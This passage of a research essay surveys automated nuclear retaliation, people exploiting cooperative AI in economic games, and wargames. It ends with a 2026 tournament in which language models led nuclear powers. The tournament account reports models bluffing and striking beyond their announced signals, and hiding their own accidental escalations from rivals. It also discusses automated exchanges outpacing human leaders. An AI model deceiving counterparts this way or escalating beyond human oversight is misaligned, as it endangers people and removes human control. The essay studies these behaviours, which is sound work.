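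Americans were arguing about automatic retaliation well before computers could carry it out. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Pierre Gallois, a French general, admired this and thought the United States should see the need for something similar. Schelling doubted it, because he thought a country spending $50 billion a year on defence ought to have a better deterrent than guesses about its president's temper. Yet in October 1962 John F. Kennedy promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if a single nuclear missile was launched from Cuba, although his own defence policy called for responses in proportion to the provocation.

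The modern debate is about automated retaliation. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. Supporters of automation point out that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave a president less time to respond to a first strike. They argue that a system that could act without the president would make such a strike less attractive.

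*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) rejects automated nuclear retaliation for NATO countries because of the risk of malfunctions, hacking and escalation. It favors strengthening the forces that could retaliate after a first strike. That does not fully answer Lowther and McGiffin, since surviving weapons are no use if everyone with the authority to fire them is dead. But an American version of Perimeter could solve that problem by passing authority to another person, as the Soviet system did. Lowther and McGiffin's argument about speed would justify removing people altogether only if even that person would be too slow.

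### An automated threat over Estonia

In Chicken, the driver who throws out the steering wheel first gains the advantage, even if that driver is the aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated nuclear threat would help an aggressor. Some scholars already doubted that nuclear threats can win anything except the safety of one's own country. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, two prominent sceptics, found little evidence that they can, because it is so hard to believe that a government would start a nuclear war to keep something it had just seized. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into the part of Kashmir that India controlled, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept this, but India fought back.

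The experiments use a similar situation, set in 2030. The war between Russia and Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

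In one version of the story, Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other he says that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order, and the group given the automated threat also read that the system was on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said how much they would support Britain taking part.

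Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times and registered their predictions in advance. The first two samples came from the British public. In the third, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table gives the effect of automating the threat.

| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
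|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference, at about 39% for both threats |
| Willingness to back down | Higher, with 20% strongly opposed to intervening instead of 10.9% | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant | Higher, with support for intervening about 9 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

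The second experiment was a harder test because it did not tell people outright, as the first had, that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement because a real system might allow someone to override it. People still found the automated threat more credible, but there was no longer clear evidence that it made them more willing to give way.

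The MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat, although on average they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz admit the inconsistency and suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, partly because nobody can reason with a computer, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to such an unusual threat.

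Neither explanation would apply to a calculating machine in the MPs' place. If it put the chance of a launch at 39% in both cases and expected the same damage, it would make the same choice both times. Automation may therefore have put extra pressure on the MPs only because they were human.

The effect was limited even among people. In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of participants supported intervening, whichever threat they had read about. The nine-point difference among the 117 MPs amounts to ten or eleven people. Each MP also saw both versions, which may have made the contrast more obvious than it would be in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research to defend this design, which gets more information from a small sample. They had also expected the automated threat to increase public support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, but found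 no significant change. They think any nuclear threat from Russia, automated or not, may have already pushed support close to its maximum.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the article, reports that explicit nuclear threats of either kind were more credible and more effective than an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. This supports being clear about the punishment for crossing a red line, but it doesn't test the kind of ambiguity used at Quemoy, where it was unclear which attacks would bring a response.

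All of these experiments measured how people reacted to a description of a machine. Nobody tried to coerce a machine, and no machine made any decisions. Participants could also take the machine's existence for granted. Real governments could not, because Russia would be very unlikely to show them its source code and would have strong reasons to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think a leader's claim to have such a machine would be easier to believe if he were losing a war or did not trust his own generals.

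The machine in the story is dangerous because it does not calculate and will launch whatever the consequences. The threat of that launch protects an invasion. Predictable retaliation can therefore defend whatever its owner chooses, including land he has just seized. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that Putin's threat could count as deterrence, because he is telling NATO not to act, or as compellence, because he is telling it to abandon a promise to an ally.

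### False alarms and faster wars

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the report was a computer error and did not pass it on to his superiors. A machine programmed to retaliate as soon as it received such a warning would have started a nuclear war. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, would not have, because it waited for an actual explosion and a dead communications link. The machine in the Estonian story relies on early-warning sensors, so it could mistake a false alarm for an attack.

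A country considering an automatic retaliation system has to compare the attacks the system would prevent with the wars it would start by accident. Suppose the country faces a 0.3% chance of nuclear attack each year, and automatic retaliation would reduce this to 0.1%. If the system also launches by mistake once in 200 years on average, that adds 0.5% a year. The total annual risk of nuclear war doubles to about 0.6%, even though the system deters two-thirds of attacks. Nobody knows the real numbers, and there has been too little nuclear war to provide much data for training or testing such a system. An outsider who wanted two countries to fight could also try to hack it or feed it false signals.

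A machine that nobody can stop is also dangerous when an attacker makes a mistake. Schelling considers an enemy who has gone too far to turn back, or whose allies have stopped obeying him. A defender who has threatened certain war must then either fight or back down and reveal the bluff, and an unstoppable machine removes the option of backing down. If the threat was only a one-in-twenty chance of war, the defender will probably avoid war. Certain retaliation therefore works best against an enemy who understands the rule and controls his own forces, while a small risk is safer against one who may not.

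A second automatic system makes this worse. Payne thinks the fear of an unstoppable machine helps its owner compel an enemy only if the enemy hasn't turned on a machine of his own. Two machines that retaliate only when attacked might go years without launching, but each would retaliate against the other's mistaken launch as if it were a real attack. If each launches by mistake once in 200 years, the yearly risk of an accidental war rises to about 1%. If their owners' red lines overlap, war may start without any mistake. If NATO had automated its promise to defend Estonia, the Russian invasion would have set off NATO's attack, and that attack would have set off Russia's missiles.

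Such a war could also move too fast for anyone to intervene. In the 2020 wargame mentioned earlier, which RAND designed around a conventional conflict, players signaled how committed they were by how much freedom they gave their autonomous systems. The speed of those systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. A government that shows resolve by giving its machines more freedom thus risks leaving itself less time to notice a mistake or negotiate. One game isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen.

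The RAND researchers also thought that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones. That fits Schelling's account of Berlin, where the garrison was convincing because its soldiers could die. A garrison of drones might fight harder, but losing it would put less pressure on a president to go to war. However, the researchers found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to defend an ally.

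Retaliation can be predictable without being fast. An attacker who is certain that it will come next week has no more to gain from attacking than one who expects it within a second. The defending country could use the week to check its sensors and telephone the other side. But it can wait only if its weapons and chain of command would survive that long, and countries that doubt this are also the most tempted to automate their response.

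## Do people press harder against machines they expect to give way?

In the Estonian experiments, people decided whether to back down from a machine's threat. Other researchers have studied how hard people press a machine that might back down. Most of their experiments are games with small cash prizes, and a few are wargames.

People might press a machine harder than a person because they are more confident that it will give way, as critics of calculating machines predict, or because they feel less bad about taking advantage of it. The first reason is more relevant to a military crisis, because any attacker wants to know what his opponent will do, but few hold back out of sympathy for the opposing government.

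### Games for a dollar or two

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants knew whether they were playing an anonymous human or an AI agent. In the first experiments, the researchers told them that the AI was being developed to reason much as humans do. The AI made each choice about as often as human players had.

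In the Chicken experiment, 204 people played for points worth two cents each. Both players got 70 points if both swerved and nothing if neither did. If only one swerved, that player got 20 and the other got 100. People had similar expectations of both kinds of partner: 67% predicted that a human would swerve, and 70% predicted that the AI would. But 44% went straight against the AI, compared with 31% against a human. Among those who expected their partner to swerve, 43% went straight against the AI and 27% against a human.

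The other games gave people different incentives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. In the Trust game, the first player can settle for 30 points each or trust the second player, who then either gives both players 70 or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. In the Stag Hunt, a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 50 points instead of 100, and the partner gets nothing.

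| Game | Participants | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player's choice) | 403 in both roles | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (cooperating means swerving) | 204 | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

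The small gap in the Stag Hunt was not statistically significant. Cheating there would have put people ahead of the AI but lost them money, so the result suggests that they exploited the AI when they could profit from it and were not simply trying to beat it.

The gap was largest in the Trust game, where the second player already knew the AI had trusted her. Chicken is closer to a military confrontation, but the evidence from it is weaker. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the gaps in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma would both have narrowly missed the standard 5% threshold for significance. When Karpus and colleagues repeated Chicken with 214 people and different descriptions of the AI, more people swerved than before. The researchers attributed this partly to less exploitation of the AI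 and partly to greater caution and goodwill during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they repeated the Trust game with 422 people, the exploitation persisted.

Even in the original Chicken experiment, most people swerved against the AI, though more did so against a human. A player who cared only about money should have gone straight if he thought his partner was more than 40% likely to swerve. Against a partner that swerved 69% of the time, going straight earned about 69 points on average and swerving about 55. Some people may have swerved for the guaranteed 20 points, but that reason applied equally whether the partner was an AI or a human.

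Participants did not think the machine was more certain than a person to give way, so the experiment can't show what happens when they do. Crashing also left a player only 20 points worse off than giving way to someone who went straight. An opponent's predictability matters far more when a crash would be disastrous, as in the earlier Chicken example. The players chose at the same time without communicating, so neither could visibly commit to going straight, as a driver does by throwing out the steering wheel.

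### Guilt and its limits

Karpus and colleagues designed another game, Reciprocity, to find out how people treat a partner who has clearly been kind to them. By the last move, the second player has given up a safe payoff for no possible gain, trusting the first player to share. The first player can then split the prize or keep all of it. 43% of first players shared with a human partner, but only 22% shared with an AI. Those who kept everything also felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI. About 50 people in each group reached the last move.

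People in some countries may feel guiltier about exploiting machines than people in others. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the 604 Americans who had earlier played the same two games, the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players cooperated with the AI and 66% with a human. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with the AI and with a human at almost identical rates, 41% and 42%.

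The ten-point gap in the Japanese Trust game was not statistically significant and was clearly smaller than the American one, though this does not prove that people in Japan treat machines and humans alike. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. This fits the idea that guilt restrains people, although the researchers had not predicted this result and asked about feelings only after the game. They did not include Chicken in the comparison.

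In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants were more considerate towards a machine, and more willing to return its favours, when they knew that a human would receive its earnings than when they knew that no human would. An army's machine acts for a whole population, so some attackers might extend their sympathy for those people to the machine. But a general who would feel no guilt about exploiting a human leader would treat a human and a machine alike, unless he also thought that the machine was more likely to give way.

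Other research still suggests caution about building machines that always cooperate. *The art of compensation* summarises a review of more than 90 experiments in which people playing with computerised players became more selfish and tried to exploit them. It also describes an experiment in which three people and three AI agents had to cooperate to avoid a shared loss. These mixed groups did no better than groups of six people, but the people in them earned more on average, perhaps because they let the machines contribute more.

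### Partners that can talk and retaliate

Those experiments mostly used simple agents, and people may expect something different from a language model. Barak and Costa-Gomes tested this with 72 students at the University of Edinburgh in April 2024 (*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 2025). Each of three players chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. If all three players reason the problem through and expect the others to do the same, they all choose zero.

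The students chose 29 on average against two other people and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. Many who chose zero against the models said they expected the models to reason well, and some expected them to cooperate. Most of the difference came from the students who were best at strategic reasoning, but there were only 12 of them. The students misjudged the models, which both chose 50, so any lower number would have beaten them. This is good evidence that people play differently against a machine they believe is calculating, whether or not it is. It is weaker evidence about coercion, because no one in this game could threaten or give way.

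Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher and the senior author of the 2021 experiments, says in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot for their own ends if they realise it will always cooperate. Those experiments did not test this directly, because their AI sometimes did not cooperate. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing it. In that study, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round and an exchange of messages before each choice. Some played against other students, and others played against agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. Half of the students knew for certain whether their partners were human.

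Students who knew they were playing a machine cooperated less with the cooperative agents than students did with each other, although those agents kept every promise. They cooperated with the fair agents about as much as students did with each other. The fair agents valued fairness but put their own results slightly first, and they sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal result. This suggests that an agent can protect itself from exploitation without being selfish, as long as it will sometimes refuse to cooperate. The fair agents also differed from the cooperative ones in how they wrote and how the students saw them, so the broken promises may not explain the result. Wang and colleagues say their findings are correlational.

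The partners in that experiment changed every round, so neither side could punish the other later. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) kept the partners together. Its 234 participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, a more recent OpenAI model. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One free-form conversation before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round made almost no further difference.

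A separate group chatted with another human before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who chatted with the AI, though this difference was only marginally significant and had faded by the last three games. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it didn't test whether people exploit a silent AI more than a silent person.

GPT-5.2 was predictable, but it did not give in easily. It nearly always began by cooperating and rarely cheated first, but it punished cheating for longer than people did. Two players who always cooperated earned an average of 150 points each per game. A player who cheated from the start averaged 105 against a partner that then cheated back in every round. Knowing how the AI would respond gave people a reason to cooperate with it. Human partners were less reliable, carrying out their threats to punish only about half the time.

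These results support the earlier argument that a predictable response can deter. They apply best to rivals who can talk and expect to deal with each other again. They apply less well to a surprise attack that destroys the other side's ability to respond, because that is more like a single round.

### Driverless cars

On a road, a driverless car may be more predictable than a human driver. Suppose a pedestrian will step out in front of a vehicle only if the chance of being hit is below one in a million. She will wait for a human driver if one in 10,000 is looking at a phone and would not stop, but she will step out in front of a driverless car that fails to stop only once in ten million times. She may feel just as guilty about delaying the car's passengers as about delaying a human driver, but she has less to fear. This is the reasoning behind Payne's example of the car with eyes, and the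 Chicken experiment could not test it.

Researchers often use traffic to explain their games. Karpus and colleagues describe two cars meeting where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If one driver expects the other to slow down, he can push through. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their participants played online for points and faced no risk of a collision.

The evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues write that drivers are more likely to deny the right of way at a junction to a driverless car than to another human driver. They cite a 2019 newspaper story about drivers and pedestrians "bullying" Uber's self-driving cars, and a 2020 journal article about whether people are ready to bully automated vehicles. The newspaper story is an anecdote and doesn't show how often the same people cut in front of each other. People who are ready to bully a car may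 also not do it. A better test would be to count how often drivers give way to clearly marked driverless cars and to ordinary cars at the same junctions.

Deroy warns that if nobody lets driverless cars into traffic, they will form traffic jams of their own at the side of the road. The 2021 experiments did not test this prediction.

Even solid evidence that people bully driverless cars would be hard to apply to a military crisis. A manufacturer can make its cars more assertive, for example by having them edge forward when it is their turn. But unlike Payne's military machine, the cars can't threaten the people who bully them.

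### A Taiwan crisis with two American councils

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a wargame that comes closer to military coercion. George Mason University's National Security Institute ran it once, over three turns, in December 2023. Two American councils, each advising the president, managed the same imaginary crisis over Taiwan. One council was made up of nine people, many of them former officials, and GPT-4 played all nine members of the other. A team of institute staff played China against both councils and responded to each separately.

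The crisis began when an American destroyer, the USS Barry, broke down near Taiwan and Chinese vessels surrounded it. The human council authorised the fleet to use limited lethal force if necessary to reach the ship. GPT-4 recommended acting only in defence and seeking high-level talks. When China threatened trade routes, the human council said the navy would escort merchant ships through the strait if China did not back down, and ordered a cyber operation to stop Chinese jamming. GPT-4 recommended diplomacy, limited sanctions and stronger cyber defences.

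In the last turn, Chinese troops gathered near Kinmen (Quemoy) and the Matsu Islands, both held by Taiwan. The China team backed down and withdrew its forces when it faced the human council, but when it faced GPT-4 it seized the islands and kept up a blockade to prepare for invading Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones say at one point in their summary that China decided to invade Taiwan itself, but their account of the final turn mentions only the islands.

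The human council had decided that it could not defend these islands, and it did not authorise anyone to fight for them. It planned to tell China that taking them would be a significant escalation, without saying that the United States would defend them, but to make clear that the United States would fight for Taiwan's main island. This was much like Eisenhower's vague position on Quemoy. GPT-4, by contrast, had recommended higher military readiness and preparations for a rapid response if China escalated. The China team took the islands from the council that seemed more willing to defend them.

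According to the debriefings, GPT-4's tougher line probably came too late, because the China team had already decided that the human council was more serious about using force. A machine that gives way early in a crisis may therefore get a reputation that its later threats can't undo, even if it would carry them out. The human council's bluff protected islands that it was not going to fight for, and a machine with readable code could not have bluffed that way.

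The game cannot show that the China team pressed harder because its opponent was a machine. GPT-4 was also much more cautious than the human council, and a cautious human council might have lost the islands too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need several teams to face the same cautious decisions, with half the teams believing that the decisions came from people. Karpus and colleagues could do something like this in the laboratory because their AI chose the way people had.

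Jaffer and Jones point out several other problems. The China team was made up of Americans, who may have assumed Chinese leaders would think as they did. The organisers had not fully separated the team from the human council's discussions. GPT-4 did not answer some questions, and different instructions might have made it more aggressive. It was also a poor example of a calculating machine. It ranked the safety of American personnel first throughout the crisis, even after the Barry was under way again, while the human council changed its priorities as the situation changed.

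### What players did when they didn't know the rival's AI

In early 2023, CSIS ran two games that varied what players knew about a rival's AI. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led a fictional country called Green State, which had to protect an ally from Purple State, another nuclear power. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of how widely Purple State used AI, while the other knew only that Purple State had AI. Everything else was the same, including Purple State's moves, which the organisers had written in advance.

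The two groups did not differ significantly in how much pressure they applied in the opening crisis, which parts of the enemy's military network they targeted, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But the group that did not know about Purple State's AI seemed more inclined to probe. In the first round, 60% of its responses were of medium strength, compared with 36% in the other group, which used more mild signals.

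The one significant difference came in the third round, after Purple State had launched large conventional attacks on Green State and its ally. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes to keep the war from growing. Those who did not know chose stronger conventional attacks, arguing that they had to escalate to end the fighting. Secrecy about a machine may therefore not make a rival more cautious, contrary to what the chain-store models suggested. However, one significant result among several comparisons could easily be chance. Players in each group also discussed their choices together, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of them.

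Knowing how much AI a rival uses is also different from knowing when it will give way. Players could not read Purple State's decision rule or try to exploit it, and Purple State escalated in every round whatever they did.

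## What happened when language models fought simulated crises?

In February 2026 Payne published the results of a tournament in which language models pressed each other, unlike the Taiwan wargame, where people decided how hard to press a model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a series of crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices.

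### How the games worked

Payne loosely based the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear warheads and better technology. State Beta had a much larger army and, according to the briefing, an unpredictable leader. Each model played both countries during the tournament.

On every turn, a model assessed the crisis and how far it could trust its rival, forecast the rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal announced what the model would do, but its action didn't have to match. Both players chose at the same time, then saw each other's signal and action.

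The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from one Herman Kahn drew up in the 1960s. Each action had a number, which the models never saw. These eight show the scale.

| Number | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Make a nuclear strike on a military target |
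| 725 | Make several such strikes and threaten worse |
| 850 | Threaten the rival's cities and demand surrender |
| 1,000 | Attack the rival's capital and cities with nuclear weapons |

After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher option took territory from the other, and it took more when the gap between the two options was larger. A player won outright by gaining a five-point lead. Any action numbered 125 or more had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the player who had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

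Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if nobody had won outright by then, the side with more territory won.

### GPT-5.2 before and after a deadline

The table gives the wins and losses in the 18 games between different models.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 (67%) |
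| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 (33%) |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action was 78, just below a full-scale conventional assault. Claude averaged 187 and Gemini 183. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but continued as before. In another, after Claude had used a nuclear weapon, GPT-5.2 promised "appropriate measures" and announced only that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude wrote that this was the moment to break its rival's resolve, and went on to win outright.

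Payne thinks GPT-5.2 had the wrong kind of credibility, because it reliably held back and its rivals therefore judged it safe to go further. Before each move, the models rated how reliably their rival followed through on its stated aims. GPT-5.2's rivals rated it highly credible 51% of the time, compared with 46% for Claude and 26% for Gemini.

The ratings support this less well than the games do. In games without a deadline, rivals rated GPT-5.2 highly credible only 43% of the time, slightly less often than Claude. The overall figure is high because rivals did so 67% of the time in the deadline games, when GPT-5.2 was using force. Some rivals also thought it was dishonest. Claude had some reason to call it a systematic bluffer, since GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats to Claude's 34 and often didn't carry them out. Rivals expected GPT-5.2 not to fight, whether they thought it was sincerely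 peaceful or bluffing.

That expectation became dangerous for them when there was a deadline. In one scenario, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it signalled for five turns in a row, and predicted another conventional assault. GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a nuclear strike and won. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was about one point from outright victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

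Gemini made the same mistake in a scenario where each government was fighting for its survival. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out and predicted all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then pushed the action up three steps to an attack on Gemini's cities. In another game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and an accident pushed that up one step to the same attack. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war only these two times, both by accident. Gemini was the only model to choose it deliberately, which it did once.

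Payne writes that GPT-5.2 turned its reputation into a weapon, but he leaves open whether it did so deliberately. In the reasons he quotes, GPT-5.2 cites the deadline and the territory it was losing, not having lulled its rival. Claude and Gemini had inferred from its behaviour that its rule was to hold back, but the actual rule was closer to holding back while there was still time. A rival who could read that rule directly, instead of guessing it from past moves, might have anticipated the strike.

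### Losing without giving in

Critics of calculating machines say that rivals could beat them by luring them into a trap or by coercing them with threats, but GPT-5.2's defeats look much more like the result of traps. To give in to a threat, a player has to change what he is doing because he expects something worse if he doesn't, whereas a player can fall into a trap without being coerced.

The best evidence that GPT-5.2 was cautious even when nobody was trying to frighten it is its game against a copy of itself, set in a crisis where allies were watching for signs of weakness. Neither copy went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran for all 40 turns even though one copy was slowly losing ground. If GPT-5.2's restraint had been a response to threats, we would expect it to be bolder against such a mild opponent, although this was only one game.

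The way Claude won supports the same conclusion. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but between 200 and 500 on the escalation ladder, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An unannounced strike is closer to a fait accompli than to coercion. Claude's rivals could see its recent signals and actions but still failed to adjust.

GPT-5.2's restraint also doesn't seem to have come from calculation. Its repeatedly stated aims were to reverse its losses and to keep nuclear war at a distance, and it gave the second more weight. A player that calculated only how to win territory would have escalated. Payne suspects that the restraint comes from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters may reward peaceful answers whatever the situation. He admits that nobody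 outside OpenAI can confirm this. If he is right, GPT-5.2 gave way for much the same reason as the self-driving car in his 2019 essay.

The tournament's most surprising result is that no model ever made a concession, although models that were losing sometimes became less violent. The ladder had eight options below zero, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and the models used none of them. The most accommodating option they chose was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their moves.

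Nuclear threats rarely made rivals step back. After 268 actions at the nuclear end of the ladder, the other side moved to a lower option 25% of the time. It did so even less often after an actual nuclear strike, 18% of the time according to Payne's main text and 4 times out of 28 according to an appendix. (*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives 25% for actual strikes.) Conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") did no better, and the other side stepped down after 77 of 285.

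These results seem to contradict the idea that machines are easy to coerce, but the results don't measure deterrence very well. If I threaten to strike if you advance, and you stay where you are, my threat may have worked. Payne would count it as a failure because you stayed on the same step of the ladder. We would also need to know how often rivals stepped down without being threatened. If they did so 10% of the time, the 25% rate after threats would suggest a considerable effect. If they did so 40% of the time, it would suggest that threats made rivals less likely to step down.

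In *AI as Strategist* (2026), RAND researcher Mazarr saw a similar failure to stop when he gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini several strategic scenarios and had them react to each other's moves. Even models that recognised the risk of escalation could end up in a series of moves and countermoves that led towards conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal because he used few scenarios and few models. His main worry is that such exchanges would move too fast for human leaders to follow, which would be a problem even if neither machine could intimidate the other.

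### Why a player might refuse to concede

The rules of the tournament gave players little reason to make concessions. Suppose a player expects its rival to launch a nuclear strike, which is 450 on the ladder. If it responds with a conventional assault at 80, the gap is 370 and it loses a lot of territory. If it withdraws its forces, the gap widens and it loses more. If it launches a nuclear strike too, neither side gains territory, and if it goes higher, it gains territory. The models didn't know the numbers, but they saw territory change hands after every turn.

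Nuclear war was also much less terrible in the game than it would be in reality. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a country that lost its cities only lost the game, the same result as falling five points behind without a shot being fired. Mutual destruction was a possible outcome only if both players chose all-out war on the same turn. In the earlier game of Chicken, a crash was ten times as bad as giving way. In this game, giving way and being destroyed could both end in the same defeat, so a calculating player had little reason to prefer giving way.

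A player who gave way couldn't count on relief, either. Players could propose a ceasefire, but nothing in the rules made one hold. A game ended only when one side won or surrendered, both sides destroyed each other, or time ran out. A threat needs an assurance that complying will bring relief, and no player could give one. Some scenarios also included warnings about conceding; in the one about alliances, the warning was that backing down would make allies defect.

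The rules don't fully explain the models' choices. No model chose the smallest concession, a symbolic gesture of restraint numbered −5, even though it would have lost hardly any more territory than returning to pre-crisis positions. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Models learn strategy from published writing, and the classics by Schelling, Kahn and others are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war early or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained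 on public documents would learn the exaggerated willingness without the doubts. Panda and Reddie admit they can't prove this.

Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, suggests another reason models might be harder to intimidate, one unrelated to how well they calculate. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, quotes him as saying that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. If a model gives the loss of its cities no special weight, a threat to destroy them will have little force.

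### The madman and the hawks

Gemini behaved much as the madman theory recommends. Its actions matched its signals only half the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2, and it did less than it had signaled about as often as it did more. It wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Its rivals trusted it least, and it had the lowest win rate.

This fits the disappointing record of human leaders with a strong reputation for madness, but adds little evidence. Gemini won only two fewer games than GPT-5.2 and broke even in the six they played against each other. It did badly because it lost five of its six games against Claude. Some of its madness also came from the briefing, which described Beta's leader as unpredictable. When Claude played that role, it too wrote about the advantages of an unpredictable reputation. Leaders who seem mad also coerce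 others mainly through fear of a shared catastrophe, and the rules left most of that out.

Two copies of Claude playing each other reached the nuclear end of the escalation ladder on turn 4, even though each found the other's threats credible. On turn 5, one copy was 3.95 points behind and wrote that it could not win a purely conventional contest. Two turns later it threatened the other's cities and won, ending the game. Payne calls this a "credibility trap", in which each side's confidence that the other meant what it said led both to escalate faster.

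The two GPT-5.2s also found each other highly credible, though, and theirs was one of only two games to last 40 turns. The two Geminis, which didn't trust each other, went nuclear on turn 1 and finished on turn 9. With one game of each kind, credibility doesn't predict how fast a crisis will escalate. The actions that players are credibly committed to seem to matter more. A standoff between two machines that everyone expects to retaliate but never to strike first might be very stable, although none of these games tested that.

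Accidental escalations occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions suggested that players consider explaining their accidents, but no model ever told a rival that a move had been unintended, and rivals took the moves as deliberate. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had opened a "madman" window, because Claude might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. An earlier section described the risk that two automatic systems would treat each other's mistakes as attacks. These models could have reduced that risk by explaining their accidents, but they preferred to keep their rivals uncertain.

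### How much 21 games can tell us

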